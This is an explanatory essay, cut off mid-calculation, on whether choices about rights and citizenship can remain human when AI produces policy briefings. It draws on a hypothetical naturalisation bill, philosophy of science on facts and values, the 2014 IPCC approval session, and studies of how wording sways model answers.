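# Can choices about rights and membership stay human when AI supplies the analysis?

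## What would it mean to keep these choices human?

Governments and parliaments use artificial intelligence to search records, summarise documents, forecast the effects of laws and draft text. Many writers who welcome this would still keep certain decisions for people, above all those about constitutional rights and about who belongs to the political community. They propose that AI systems supply the analysis and people make the choice. Whether that division can hold depends on which tasks count as analysis and which count as choice, which is easier to see in a single case.

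### A citizenship bill

In a hypothetical case, a parliament must decide whether to let foreigners apply for citizenship after five years of residence instead of ten. Members have a week and many other bills to read. The parliament's research service asks for a briefing from a large language model, an AI program trained on text to answer questions, summarise and draft. It produces twelve pages covering the present law, the rules in neighbouring countries, two options (ten years or five), a forecast of applications under each, the likely effects on employment and public spending, and a summary of the arguments. Members read the briefing, debate and vote.

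Analysis informs a choice by describing the problem, listing options, predicting effects and summarising arguments. The whole briefing appears to be analysis. The choice is the decision itself, including how much weight to give each value. Even if the forecast were perfect and every member believed it, they could still disagree, because one might care most that people who live under the laws have a say in making them, and another that new citizens have had time to form ties to the country. If a shorter period brings more of the first and less of the second, the members face a value trade-off, where more of one thing people care about means less of another. Facts alone do not settle how much of each to have.

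Framing is the selection, wording and ordering of the options and considerations given to a decision-maker. The same forecast could be headed "Costs of early naturalisation" or "Years without a vote", and both could be accurate. The briefing also compares only two residence periods, leaving out both seven years and five years with a language examination. A member who checks every sentence will find no errors but will still have seen only one of several versions of the problem.

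A reservation is a rule or principle that people, not an AI system, must decide a certain class of questions. Reservations can draw the line between analysis and choice in different places. A mild one for this bill would let only elected members vote on it. A stricter one would also forbid the AI system from recommending an option or drawing up the list of options.

### Why rights and membership

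Rights questions are about what the state may not do to a person, or must guarantee them, even when a majority would prefer otherwise. One example is whether the police may search a phone without a warrant. Membership questions are about who belongs to the political community: who can become a citizen, who may vote, and who can lose either status. The citizenship bill raises a membership question that also affects rights, since citizenship usually brings the vote and a secure right to stay.

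Both kinds of question are fundamental in the sense that they set the terms on which all other decisions are made. A parliament that sets the fuel tax too high can lower it next year, and the voters who paid the tax can throw the government out. A parliament that changes the citizenship rule changes who those voters are. One that narrows free speech changes what critics of the fuel tax may say about it. Mistakes here can damage the means by which a country corrects its mistakes. (Membership has an extra difficulty, the boundary problem: a group cannot settle democratically who belongs to it without already having a membership.)

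Many value trade-offs are not fundamental in this sense. A speed limit trades lives against travel time, but few people would demand a special constitutional rule for it. Reserving choices about rights and membership for humans therefore covers only some value judgments, and defenders of this approach need to explain why it should stop there.

### Caputo's three types of decision

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo (2026) sets out the division of labour clearly. He thinks AI could make the work of US agencies easier for courts, Congress and the public to understand, and he also proposes records and audits. But he expects different things of AI in three types of administrative action.

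Routine adjudication applies fairly definite criteria to many individual cases, as when an official decides whether an applicant's medical condition meets the legal definition of disability. Caputo expects AI to help a good deal here by processing applications, flagging unusual cases and explaining refusals to applicants. Technical rulemaking uses scientific and economic evidence to set general rules, such as air-quality standards. He says AI cannot remove the scientific uncertainty, but it can lower the cost of compiling and reading the enormous records that such rules generate. The remaining type is the value-laden trade-off, where reasonable people disagree even if the scientists agree. His examples are weighing emissions cuts against avoiding disruption to production, drug safety against patients' access to drugs, and privacy against security.

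The citizenship bill would involve all three kinds of decision. An official who checks whether an applicant has lived in the country long enough is doing routine adjudication. A ministry that works out which documents reliably prove residence is doing something like technical rulemaking. Choosing whether to require five years of residence or ten is a value-laden trade-off.

For decisions of that last type, Caputo wants AI to "clarify what decisions are being made" and leave people to make them. The system would show the trade-offs, identify who wins and who loses under each policy, and present the choice in terms that democratic institutions can evaluate. His argument is that technical systems, however capable they become, cannot make a decision legitimate. A legitimate decision is one that the people subject to it have reason to accept as binding even if they disagree with it.

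This argument from legitimacy is stronger than the one that often appears in public debate, because it does not rely on AI systems being bad at making these choices and so does not weaken as they improve. John Palfrey, who heads the MacArthur Foundation, a US philanthropy, reaches a conclusion close to Caputo's in *If AI thinks for us, democracy will suffer*. But his argument that AI cannot decide which questions are worth asking or which outcomes are worth pursuing is a claim about ability. Any current chatbot will propose questions and rank outcomes on request, and if it does so badly today, it may do so better next year.

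Caputo calls the chief danger "values laundering", in which an AI system appears to resolve a trade-off and hides the value judgment behind an appearance of neutrality. Suppose the briefing gave each residence period a score and reported seven years as "optimal". The score would depend on how much weight was given to ties to the country relative to the vote, but the member would see only the result. Caputo notes that scholars have described scientific advice to governments in much the same way, so the practice is older than AI. He also warns that framing by AI must inform deliberation and not manipulate it.

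The typology does not fully separate value choices from technical ones, though. Caputo's description of technical rulemaking includes deciding how much cost is justified for how much reduction in risk, which is a value trade-off by any ordinary definition. A government that reserved only the third type for people would leave many trade-offs in the second, where they look like technical work. Caputo also writes about agencies, which often lack clear authority from Congress to settle the value questions they face. A parliament voting on citizenship has that authority, but it too runs the risk that much of the weighing took place before anyone voted.

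### Three senses of "entirely human"

That risk is hard to discuss while "human decision" means several things at once. People who want a choice to stay entirely human may be asking for any of the following:

- Authority: people hold the final say. No residence period changes until the members vote.
- Reasons: people's own reasons determine the result. The law comes out at five years because of how the members themselves weighed the considerations.
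- Agenda: people also set the question and the options. Members decided that the bill should be about length of residence, and which lengths to compare.

An arrangement can satisfy the authority sense and fail the other two. In the week before the vote, most members read only the summary, which opens with the gains in employment and calls five years "the modern standard", and they vote for five. If the summary had opened with ties to the country, they would have voted for ten. None of them asks whether citizenship should depend on years at all, because the briefing doesn't include that option. Elected members cast every vote freely, but the order of the paragraphs determines the outcome.

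A choice can also be human in the reasons sense but not in the agenda sense, or the reverse. Members might debate two options that a model picked, using arguments they would defend to any constituent. Or they might write their own list of five options and then adopt whichever one the model ranked first.

Parliaments have arguably never met the two stricter standards, since civil servants wrote the briefings, party whips told members how to vote, and lobbyists supplied the amendments. "Their own reasons" therefore can't mean "reasons that nobody else influenced". AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, an interim study by a research and advocacy group in Germany and Switzerland, accepts that opacity, bias and unclear influence were always risks in government, but warns that chatbots may reproduce them in a form that is harder to notice. If officials across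 a ministry put similar prompts to similar systems, the answers will tend to agree, and the agreement can look like a consensus reached independently. A parliamentary committee can also summon the civil servant who left out the seven-year option and ask her why. A model will produce an explanation too, but it may not describe what caused the omission.

### How far this has already gone

US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, up from 1,757 the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Of these, 445, or about one in eight, were designated "high-impact", according to Caputo. About half (1,818) had reached deployment or a pilot, and Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) lists summarisation among the uses. The inventory is evidence of how widely agencies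 are adopting AI, but because it counts tools rather than decisions, it is poor evidence of how often AI informs decisions that involve value trade-offs. One summarising tool may contribute to thousands of memoranda, or to none that matter.

Parliaments are adopting AI too. In preliminary data from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organisation of national parliaments, 88% of parliaments report using it (*Implementing AI in parliaments*, 2026). The briefing on the citizenship bill is also plausible. At a conference in Brussels in November 2026, the secretary-general of the United Arab Emirates' Federal National Council stressed the importance of AI tools in preparing parliamentary studies and briefings (WAM, *FNC Secretary-General highlights AI applications at World e-Parliament Conference in Brussels*, 2026).

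Institutions mostly respond by promising that humans will keep authority. On 12 November 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on AI by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. Under the resolution, AI may support lawmaking but should not replace human political responsibility or lead to purely automated political decisions (The Brussels Times, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*). Earlier that month the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, told members that they remain personally responsible for every legislative decision (Kitson 2026, *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*).

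The Parliament's secretary-general, Alessandro Chiocchetti, asked for somewhat more at the same event. According to Dnews' *Μέτσολα σε ευρωβουλευτές*, he warned against handing political debate to a chatbot, and said that people should write and check every text that goes to a vote and be willing to defend it. Being willing to defend a text is closer to the reasons sense. But his example was a plain error. A chatbot gave a member a wrong answer on a point of law, and the Parliament's lawyers needed two days to disprove it. Checking can catch a mistake like that, but it is much less useful against a briefing that leaves out the seven-year option and is otherwise true in every sentence.

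Canadian politicians have been arguing, more or less, about whether a member's own reasons must decide the member's vote. The Economist ran House of Commons remarks of more than 100 words through a detection tool, which flagged as much as 20% of what members said in late 2025 as AI-generated. CityNews' *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (2026) reports the figure and the members' reactions. The reactions are more informative than the figure, because detectors make mistakes and using AI to write a speech doesn't show how a member decided to vote. Ben Carr, a Liberal member who does not use AI himself, thought it "somewhat problematic" to generate a whole speech, but he held that a member can still represent a community while using AI "to generate your thoughts and your views and your perspectives". He is right if representing people means holding the authority to vote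 for them. But if it means that the member's own reasons decide the vote, then whether a member who uses AI this way still represents the community is the question in dispute.

The agenda sense applies to Kazakhstan's parliament, where deputies have used AI-Quryltai, a platform still in pilot testing, to draft a first bill, on children's online safety. Qazinform's *Kazakhstan drafts its first bill using AI-Quryltai platform* quotes Yekaterina Smyshlyayeva, the deputy who heads the parliament's AI laboratory, as saying that AI "does not determine the substance of public policy". The bill's co-author, Dinara Zakiyeva, says in the same report that the platform helped the drafters develop measures, including parental controls on all platforms. It had also provided the assessment of the problem that they worked from. Both statements can be true if "determine" means "enact". In the agenda sense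 they are in tension, because the choice of measures to include in a draft is a large part of a policy's substance. Qazinform does not report which measures the deputies thought of themselves or which they rejected, which would help show how much the platform shaped the bill. A later part of the platform is meant to identify the groups a bill affects and its benefits, costs and risks, which is close to the role Caputo gives AI in value-laden decisions.

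The choice of model may also matter. Frazier and Reddie (2026), in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, suggest that whether a congressional office relies on Claude, Grok or ChatGPT could affect which policy options it dismisses or overlooks, and that long exposure to one model's assumptions could gradually change how officials evaluate trade-offs. They present these as plausible risks and have not measured them.

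Outsiders often cannot tell which of the three senses an arrangement meets, because much of the AI use in parliaments is informal and undeclared, according to the IPU. It can be just as hard to tell in ministries. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one or two hours a day with a chatbot to structure his thoughts. He gives it unsorted ideas, asks it to order them and add two or three more, thinks about the answer, and repeats the process four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch requested his official prompts under freedom-of-information law, the ministry replied that he had not used AI chatbots in his capacity as minister.

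## Can analysis be separated from values?

The proposal that AI systems analyse while people choose assumes that an analyst can inform a choice without making part of it. Scholars argued about that assumption through most of the twentieth century, when the analysts were economists, engineers and civil servants. Their arguments mostly don't depend on who or what does the analysis. They apply as much to the language model that wrote the citizenship briefing as to the research staff who would once have written it.

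### What Weber thought science could offer

The classic account of the division between analysis and values comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *Science as a Vocation* (1919), he argued that a scientist can tell a person who has to act which means will achieve her end, what side effects those means will bring, and whether her aims are consistent. If she finds the only available means repugnant, the scientist can show her that she must either accept them or give up the end. He can't tell her which to choose, because no amount of evidence about what will happen establishes which outcome is worth more.

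An economist could tell a member of parliament roughly how many more people could vote at the next election if the citizenship bill cut the residence period from ten years to five. She could also remind the member that these people would have had less time to form ties to the country before voting. In Weber's view, her work is limited to explaining such consequences.

Weber's ideal of value neutrality was less naive than its reputation suggests. He accepted that values guide what researchers choose to study, and he warned that a lecturer who claims to let the facts speak for themselves has found the most unfair way of pressing a political position on students. Most social scientists now reject his ideal, but Hammersley (2017) defends most of it and thinks critics have largely misread him. Weber's central claim, that evidence does not determine which goals to pursue, has lasted well. Pournaras,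 Majumdar and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* about software that optimises social systems, arguing that no established science determines which goal it should optimise for.

Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher, thought that Weber had left the choice of ends outside the reach of reason. In *The Scientization of Politics and Public Opinion*, an essay from the 1960s, he called this the decisionist model. Experts supply the means, and politicians pick the ends by an act of will that no argument can finally justify. In the technocratic model, the experts' part grows until little remains for the politician. Circumstances appear to determine the best policy, and he carries it out. Habermas objected that this treats questions about how people should live together as engineering problems. He preferred a pragmatist model, taken from the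 American philosopher John Dewey, in which experts and politicians keep questioning each other in public and citizens join in. New techniques change what people think is worth wanting, and those wants affect which techniques get developed.

In Habermas's terms, the promise that AI will analyse and humans will decide is decisionist, while the imaginary briefing that scored seven years of residence as "optimal" was technocratic. Both assume that expert work on means is free of values, but they differ over how much of politics that work can take over.

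### Citizens choose aims, experts find means

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano defends the division of labour on democratic grounds. In *The Rule of the Many* (1996) and later essays, he argues that citizens of a modern state have neither the time nor the training to master policy in detail, and do not need to. They should choose society's aims and leave politicians, officials and experts to find the means. Citizens remain in charge as long as the means serve those aims. Parties and associations help to check this because they employ people who know enough of the science to notice when officials stop pursuing the aims citizens chose.

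"Aims" has to mean more than a list of good things. Nearly everyone values both ties to the country and votes for long-term residents, so an instruction to pursue both doesn't help an official choose between a five-year and a ten-year wait. Citizens would have to say how much of one they would give up for the other. But they can hardly say that until they know how much an extra year of waiting would reduce voting and strengthen ties, so part of the analysis has to come before the choice of aims that was supposed to direct it.

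The American political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) and *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) that policy judgments are hardly ever purely technical. He was answering defenders of guardianship, the idea, familiar from Plato, that a small group with superior knowledge should rule. Its defenders can point out that patients don't vote on the dose. But policy judgments combine technical elements with moral ones, and expertise in the technical elements doesn't give anyone special competence in the moral ones. A missile specialist can estimate how many warheads would survive a surprise attack, but her training doesn't qualify her to decide whether a government may threaten to destroy cities to deter one, or how much risk of catastrophe it should accept for how much security. A moral philosopher who knew nothing about missiles would be no better placed to make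 these decisions.

Dahl's argument is a good one against guardians, but it is also awkward for Christiano. If single judgments contain both elements, experts who believe they are only looking for means will also make moral decisions, and citizens who have only chosen aims will never see them. Who has the right to make those decisions is a separate question. Dahl argued mostly from examples, but philosophers of science have an argument for the same conclusion that identifies exactly where one such decision occurs.

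### Inductive risk

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Richard Rudner (1953) set out to show that the scientific method itself requires a value judgment, one that even a perfect scientist would have to make. He first set aside three common arguments for his own side, which were that choosing to do science reflects a value, that choosing a problem reflects another, and that scientists are only human. An opponent could answer that the first two choices come before the science starts, and that good method limits the effects of human weakness.

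Rudner argued that scientists make value judgments when they accept hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People rightly ask for more evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's physicists had required before accepting that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

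Philosophers now call this inductive risk: the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim, where how much evidence is enough depends on how bad each error would be. Rudner gave no formula, but a short derivation makes the argument precise. Suppose an analyst gives a claim the probability p. Asserting it costs a if it is false. Withholding it costs b if it is true. The other two outcomes, asserting a truth and withholding a falsehood, cost nothing. Then:

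expected cost of asserting = (1 − p) × a

expected cost of withholding = p × b

She should assert the claim when the first cost is smaller than the second, that is, when (1 − p)a < pb. Adding pa to both sides gives a < p(a + b), so the condition is:

p > a / (a + b)

Suppose the evidence gives a probability of 0.7 to the sentence "The naturalisation offices could cope with a five-year rule". One analyst thinks including the sentence if it is false would be nine times as bad as omitting it if it is true, because a backlog would leave families waiting for years. Her threshold for including it is therefore 0.9, and she leaves it out. Her colleague gives the opposite weighting, because an unfounded fear of backlogs could keep thousands of residents from voting. His threshold is 0.1, so he includes it. They have read the same evidence, they agree on the probability, and neither has reasoned badly,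 but members of parliament get a different briefing depending on which of them wrote it.

Each analyst needs to judge only the ratio of a to b, not how bad either error is in absolute terms. Someone who ignores the ratio and asserts whatever is more likely than not has set the threshold at 0.5, which is correct only if the two errors are equally bad. Conventions can also hide the decision. Many researchers test for effects at a 5% significance level, so when no effect exists, the test will still give a positive result about one time in twenty. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's concession that there is "nothing sacred" about the customary levels.

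### Reporting probabilities and hedging

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey argued that scientists' job is to report probabilities and leave the rest to whoever must act, so they need not accept or reject hypotheses. He pointed out that the same hypothesis bears on many decisions, and that a mistake does more harm in some than in others. The evidence that a batch of vaccine is safe might be good enough for giving it to animals but not to children, so no single threshold could be right for the hypothesis in every case. On Jeffrey's plan, the briefing would read "70% likely that the offices could cope", and each member would apply her own a and b.

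Rudner anticipated this reply and answered that a scientist who reports that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgment. His answer is too quick, because an analyst can be 70% confident of something without first accepting a second claim about her own confidence. If she did need to accept the second claim, she would presumably need a third to support it. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with Rudner's critics on this point but gives a new argument for his conclusion as it applies to people who advise governments. Her argument rests partly on the form in which advisers have to communicate.

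The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, illustrates how hard it is to separate analysis from values. Its authors report likelihood in set phrases ranging from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and "likely" covers everything from 66% upwards. An author whose evidence supports something close to 66% must decide which phrase to use. Each choice could mislead readers in a different direction, and the author has to judge which would be worse.

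Gregor Betz, a German philosopher, proposes another way to keep values out of analysis. His *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) argues that an analyst who is unsure of a claim can weaken it until she is practically certain of it. For example, "applications will double" becomes "applications will rise, probably by somewhere between 40% and 150%". In the formula, this hedging raises p above any threshold that a sensible reader might set. A statement that is 99.9% certain clears the threshold whether asserting it falsely would be nine times as bad as withholding it (a threshold of 0.9) or ninety times as bad (about 0.99).

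Delegates did something like this at an IPCC meeting in Berlin in April 2014. The draft stated with "high confidence" that more than half of all carbon dioxide emissions since 1750, about 1,100 of 2,000 gigatonnes, had occurred in the previous 40 years. China asked how confidence could be high when emissions from forestry and other land use were so uncertain. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014), the delegates settled on "about half", dropped the two totals and kept the "high confidence". Nobody had to weigh one kind of error against another. The new sentence was less specific, although readers could still work out the totals from the sentences that followed.

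Hedging generally makes claims less precise, and enough of it produces sentences like "applications may rise". Deciding how much precision to give up for a lower risk of being wrong is itself a small trade-off. Betz could say that the analyst should print several versions of a claim, from bold to cautious, but a twelve-page briefing has room to do this for only a few claims, and somebody has to choose which ones.

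Still, Jeffrey and Betz limit what Rudner established. Where a reader can use a probability or a range, the analyst doesn't have to set the threshold for her. A parliament could require its briefings to give the 70% and let the members argue about backlogs and votes. That would move a value judgment from the analyst to the people who are supposed to make it.

### Values in the data

Both replies assume that the evidence is ready-made and that values can enter only when someone draws a conclusion from it. Philosophers had long defended a similar separation. Heather Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that they distinguished the context of discovery from the context of justification, and meant justification to rest on reason and evidence alone.

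Douglas's best-known example, from *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), concerns dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists examined liver slides from rats that had been given dioxin, looking for tumours. Three evaluations of the same slides between 1978 and 1990 produced different counts because many slides were borderline. Wrongly classifying a borderline slide as cancerous could lead to needless regulation, while wrongly classifying it as harmless could endanger people's health. Analysts then use the resulting count as data, so the probability they report depends on how the pathologist classified the borderline slides.

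Douglas allows values to help decide how much evidence is enough, but not to replace evidence. Under this rule, a pathologist may require stronger evidence before calling a slide harmless because a mistake could kill people, but she may not call it harmless because she wants the chemical industry to prosper.

Jeffrey has an answer to the dioxin case, at least in principle. The pathologist could report a probability for every slide, and the analyst could carry all of them through the calculation. People rarely work like this because it is laborious, but software could handle many more probabilities than a laboratory team. This part of Douglas's argument therefore rests on limits of time and effort that may shrink.

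Definitions are harder to deal with. The forecast of citizenship applications starts from a count of people who have lived in the country for five years. A statistician has to settle whether the count includes a student who spent eight months of that time abroad, or a woman whose permit lapsed for three weeks. She is deciding what "lived in the country" will mean, and she has no probability to report because she isn't uncertain about any fact. Her decision will raise or lower the forecast.

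Governments can be reluctant to admit that they have made a choice of this kind. The Berlin summary added up greenhouse gases, weighting each by how much it warms the planet over 100 years. Methane warms strongly but breaks down in about a decade, so counting over 20 years would roughly triple its weight. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Brazil proposed saying that the choice of measure and time horizon "involves explicit or implicit value judgments", wording from another volume of the same assessment. The United States suggested saying instead that the best measure depends on which aspects of climate change people consider most important for the purpose. The agreed footnote says, correctly, that all such measures have limitations and uncertainties, but this makes a decision about how much the next few decades matter sound like measurement error.

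### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Some of the words analysts use already contain an evaluation. Philosophers, following Bernard Williams, call the ideas behind these words thick concepts. Hilary Putnam gave the example of "cruel" in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002). A historian who calls a king cruel both reports how he treated people and condemns him for it.

"Integration" also both describes and evaluates. People who call an immigrant well integrated are describing her job, her command of the language or her friends, and also judging that things have gone as they should. People who say seasonal workers are exploited are describing their wages and conditions and also accusing the employer. It would be hard to write a briefing on citizenship without words like these. *Cartography of pathways* (Edenhofer and Kowarsch, 2015) gives "efficiency", "vulnerability",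 "risk" and "development" as further examples, though many readers would take them for purely technical terms.

Putnam argued that the descriptive and evaluative parts of these words can't be neatly separated, because nobody can tell which new cases a thick concept covers without understanding the evaluation. A person who couldn't see what anyone had against exploitation would have trouble distinguishing it from hard bargaining. The same difficulty can arise if an analyst reports the employment rates and language-test scores of recent immigrants and leaves the members to decide whether to approve. People may disagree about whether an immigrant is integrated if she runs a thriving shop and has three children doing well at school but speaks little of the national language. More facts about her might not help, because they may also disagree about why integration matters.

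Replacing the word "integration" with a table of employment rates still helps, because the table is more informative and gives a sceptical member something to check. But the members asked about integration, and the analyst who chose the employment rate to represent it has answered part of their question for them. If the table showed language scores instead, the shopkeeper would lower the figures. Putnam accepted that people can distinguish describing from evaluating, but he denied that every statement belongs wholly to one or the other. The table is a fair example, because it reports employment rates and also reflects a judgement about what counts as integration.

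### Mapping ends and means together

The economist Ottmar Edenhofer and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch accept that facts and values are entangled and ask what experts should do about it. They reject both the technocratic and the decisionist model because both assume that advice about means can be free of values. They argue that in practice such advice often makes a disputed political position look like scientific consensus. This is close to what Caputo calls values laundering. The political scientist Roger Pielke calls experts who do this, deliberately or not, "stealth issue advocates".

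Edenhofer and Kowarsch's alternative, the pragmatic-enlightened model, develops Dewey's idea that people can judge an end only by what pursuing it would involve. They give the example of a government that wants to keep global warming below 2°C as cheaply as possible. It taxes carbon and subsidises renewable energy, and much of the new energy comes from crops grown for fuel. At first the plan appears to meet the target at the lowest cost. Analysts then examine its wider effects and find that clearing land for the crops releases greenhouse gases. Burning less fossil fuel has the added benefit of cleaner air, but the crops compete with food production and raise food prices. The government now has to add food security to its aims, and may then weigh the 2°C target differently or even revise it. Analysts who took the original aims as fixed would have looked only for the cheapest way to meet the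 target.

Experts working this way would describe several policy pathways rather than recommend one. Together with people the problem affects, they would set out each pathway's ends, means and foreseeable consequences, and the disputed assumptions behind it. The public would debate the pathways, and politicians would choose. Some years later, the experts would return to see what happened. Edenhofer compares the experts to mapmakers and the politicians to navigators.

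A map for the citizenship bill would look different from the twelve-page briefing. One pathway might start from the aim of giving residents an early vote and lead to a five-year rule without an examination. Another might start from ties to the country and lead to seven years with a language test. Analysts might then find that the test mostly excludes older people who have lived in the same neighbourhood for decades. A member who had favoured the test because she valued ties to the country would then have a reason to reconsider what she meant by ties, a question that she was supposed to settle before the experts started under Christiano's scheme.

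The weak point is the choice of pathways. Nobody can map them all, and Edenhofer and Kowarsch themselves quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's remark that "definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". They would involve policymakers and other interested groups in the selection and make sure the pathways reflect opposing political positions. That spreads the power more widely, though somebody still decides whom to invite. They also admit that the work is enormous. A parliament with only a week could not get it from human experts in time. A language model could draft ten pathways in an afternoon, so AI might make the mapping approach practical for ordinary bills, provided someone could check the results.

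### How the IPCC grouped countries

Edenhofer co-chaired the IPCC working group whose summary the Berlin meeting had to approve, and he and Kowarsch say their model guided the group's work to some extent. He opened the week with the comparison to mapmakers and navigators. The meeting is therefore a reasonable test of how the approach works among governments with a lot at stake. Governments approve such summaries line by line and can delete anything they can't agree on, as the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) explains in *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014).

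The draft showed emissions trends for the World Bank's four income groups of countries (low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high). The Earth Negotiations Bulletin records the authors' technical reasons for this choice: researchers use income widely, it was the most important determinant of emissions among the indicators they had assessed, and four groups kept the countries within each one as similar as possible.

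The objections were also partly technical. The IPCC's (2014) report of the session lists 13 delegations that recorded reservations, including India, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and the Maldives. Ten attached written statements, several of them nearly identical. In its statement, Malaysia argued that assigning countries permanently to an income group distorts the results when some countries move between groups and others do not. The worry is real because a country that has recently become richer has probably burned more fuel in the process, so sorting countries by their present income puts many of the fast-growing emitters in the same group and raises that group's measured emissions growth.

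Other objections were openly political. Some delegates complained that income does not "capture history", and that negotiators would use the summary in talks on a new climate agreement. Negotiators had long divided the world into industrialised countries, which carried most of the obligations, and the rest. A chart by income would draw attention to emissions growth in countries such as China, which had fewer obligations. The authors answered that the older categories, "developed" and "developing", would also hide something, because they would put the poorest states, whose emissions remained low, in the same group as China.

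Both sides had a point. Each grouping could be accurate, and each made some comparisons easy and others almost impossible. Choosing between them meant choosing a framing, and anyone who knew the negotiations could predict whom each grouping would embarrass.

A smaller group of delegates worked on the problem for three days. Some countries suggested a footnote saying that the categories had no meaning outside the IPCC, but others found that insufficient. The authors then offered four very similar groups, with the word "income" confined to a note on method, but that failed too. The delegates finally deleted the figures that grouped countries by income, a figure that grouped them by region, and the accompanying text. They also removed two references to chapters of the full report that used the income groups. The chapters and the technical summary remained.

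People who had worked on the report drew different lessons. PIK quotes Edenhofer as saying that the real challenge was the entanglement of facts and values, and that the attempt to be explicit about assumptions "came under attack in Berlin". David Victor, one of the authors, thought the panel's conclusions could not be separated from policy, according to Carbon Brief. Three other authors, Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, defended the governments' role. According to the Stockholm Environment Institute's summary of their article, *Political implications of data presentation*, they argue that approval gives governments some ownership, and that shielding the scientists from the approval process would probably make the document less relevant to policy.

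The episode supports Edenhofer and Kowarsch's diagnosis better than their remedy. Sorting countries into groups is among the most routine kinds of analysis, yet it involved a political judgment that the drafters could defend but not remove. Being open about that judgment didn't produce agreement. However, a small minority can block a text that needs everyone's consent, so the deletions are weak evidence of how a parliament that votes by majority would have dealt with the same charts. The draft also stopped short of full mapping because it relied mainly on one way of sorting countries. It could have shown the income groups beside the treaty's categories for readers to compare.

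Governments could at least see how the authors had classified their countries, and their delegates were in the room to object. When a citizenship briefing sorts foreign residents by nationality, income or "integration", those residents usually have no vote for the parliament that reads it, so someone else would have to notice the categories and object for them.

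## Where do value judgments enter an AI's analysis?

Sorting countries by income for the IPCC was a political judgment, and the citizenship briefing involves similar judgments at almost every stage. Someone words the question. The model then lists options, chooses what to measure, decides whose gains and losses to count and how much weight to give them, states how likely the effects are, summarises the result and, if asked, recommends an option. A human analyst would face the same decisions, but it is easier to find out which way a model's judgments lean, because researchers can ask it the same question hundreds of times, changing one detail each time.

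### The question and the options

Suppose the research officer asks the AI, "What would be the effects of cutting the residence period from ten years to five?" Her wording treats ten years as normal and puts the burden of proof on the reform. "How long should residents have to wait for a vote?" would have put that burden on the waiting period. She probably chose the first version only because the bill was worded that way.

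The model then has to interpret the words it receives. The Third Amendment to the US Constitution forbids quartering soldiers in a private house in peacetime without the owner's consent. In *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*, the law professors Andrew Coan and Harry Surden (2024) asked ChatGPT and Claude whether the amendment stops a state governor from moving into someone's home uninvited. ChatGPT's answer was no, because a governor is not a soldier, and Claude's was yes, because the amendment's purpose is to protect homes from the government. Judges have long disagreed about whether to follow a law's literal words or its purpose, and a reader who saw only one answer could easily have missed that it depended on that choice.

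*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much wording alone can change a model's decision. The researchers collected dilemmas from medicine, ethics, personal life and the US Supreme Court, and recorded which side a model chose. They then rewrote each case to emphasise a value that favoured the other side, without changing the facts. Three small models switched sides in 40% to 49% of the Supreme Court cases. But the same models also switched in roughly 19% to 25% of cases when the researchers simply paraphrased the text, so the change in emphasis accounts for only part of the switching.

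The experiment is closer to a worst case than to ordinary use, because the researchers designed each rewrite to push against the model's first answer. Some rewrites may also have changed more than the wording. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" became "a contested idea raising an open debate", which arguably removed the harm. The main results come from small models released in 2024, although Hwang and colleagues report the same pattern in larger and commercial ones. The paraphrase figure may be the more worrying one for the research officer, because she would notice if she had slanted her question but would have no reason to suspect that a synonym could matter.

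Choosing which options to list involves a judgment about which alternatives are worth a member's time, and it affects how good the reform looks. The briefing compares a five-year rule with a ten-year rule. A third option would keep the ten-year rule but let residents vote in local elections while they wait. That would remove some of the harm of the ten-year rule, and so some of the benefit of shortening it. If the briefing had included this option, its forecast for the five-year rule would be the same, but a member might no longer think the change worth making.

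### What to measure

The briefing covers effects on employment and public spending, for which the statistics office publishes figures. It could also have included the total number of years that people live under laws they have no vote on. If 40,000 residents (an invented number) each got the vote five years sooner, that total would fall by 200,000 years. Nobody publishes this figure, and a model trained on existing policy reports is likely to use the same measures they do.

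Ties to the country are harder still to measure, because people don't agree on a unit. An analyst usually puts such things in a paragraph headed "other considerations", below a table of monetary amounts. A member who wants a total can then add up only the amounts in the table, even though the analyst hasn't said that the other considerations matter less.

### Whose gains and losses count

Cost-benefit analysis adds up everyone's gains and losses, so the analyst first has to decide who "everyone" is. A person's standing is whether their gains and losses count in the analysis, and how much. In *The Issue of Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1986), Dale Whittington and Duncan MacRae borrowed the word from the courts, where it means the right to bring a case.

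Suppose, with invented figures, that the five-year rule costs citizens 2 units of well-being in total and gives resident non-citizens 5. Citizens have a weight of 1, and s is the weight on non-citizens. Then:

total = 5s − 2

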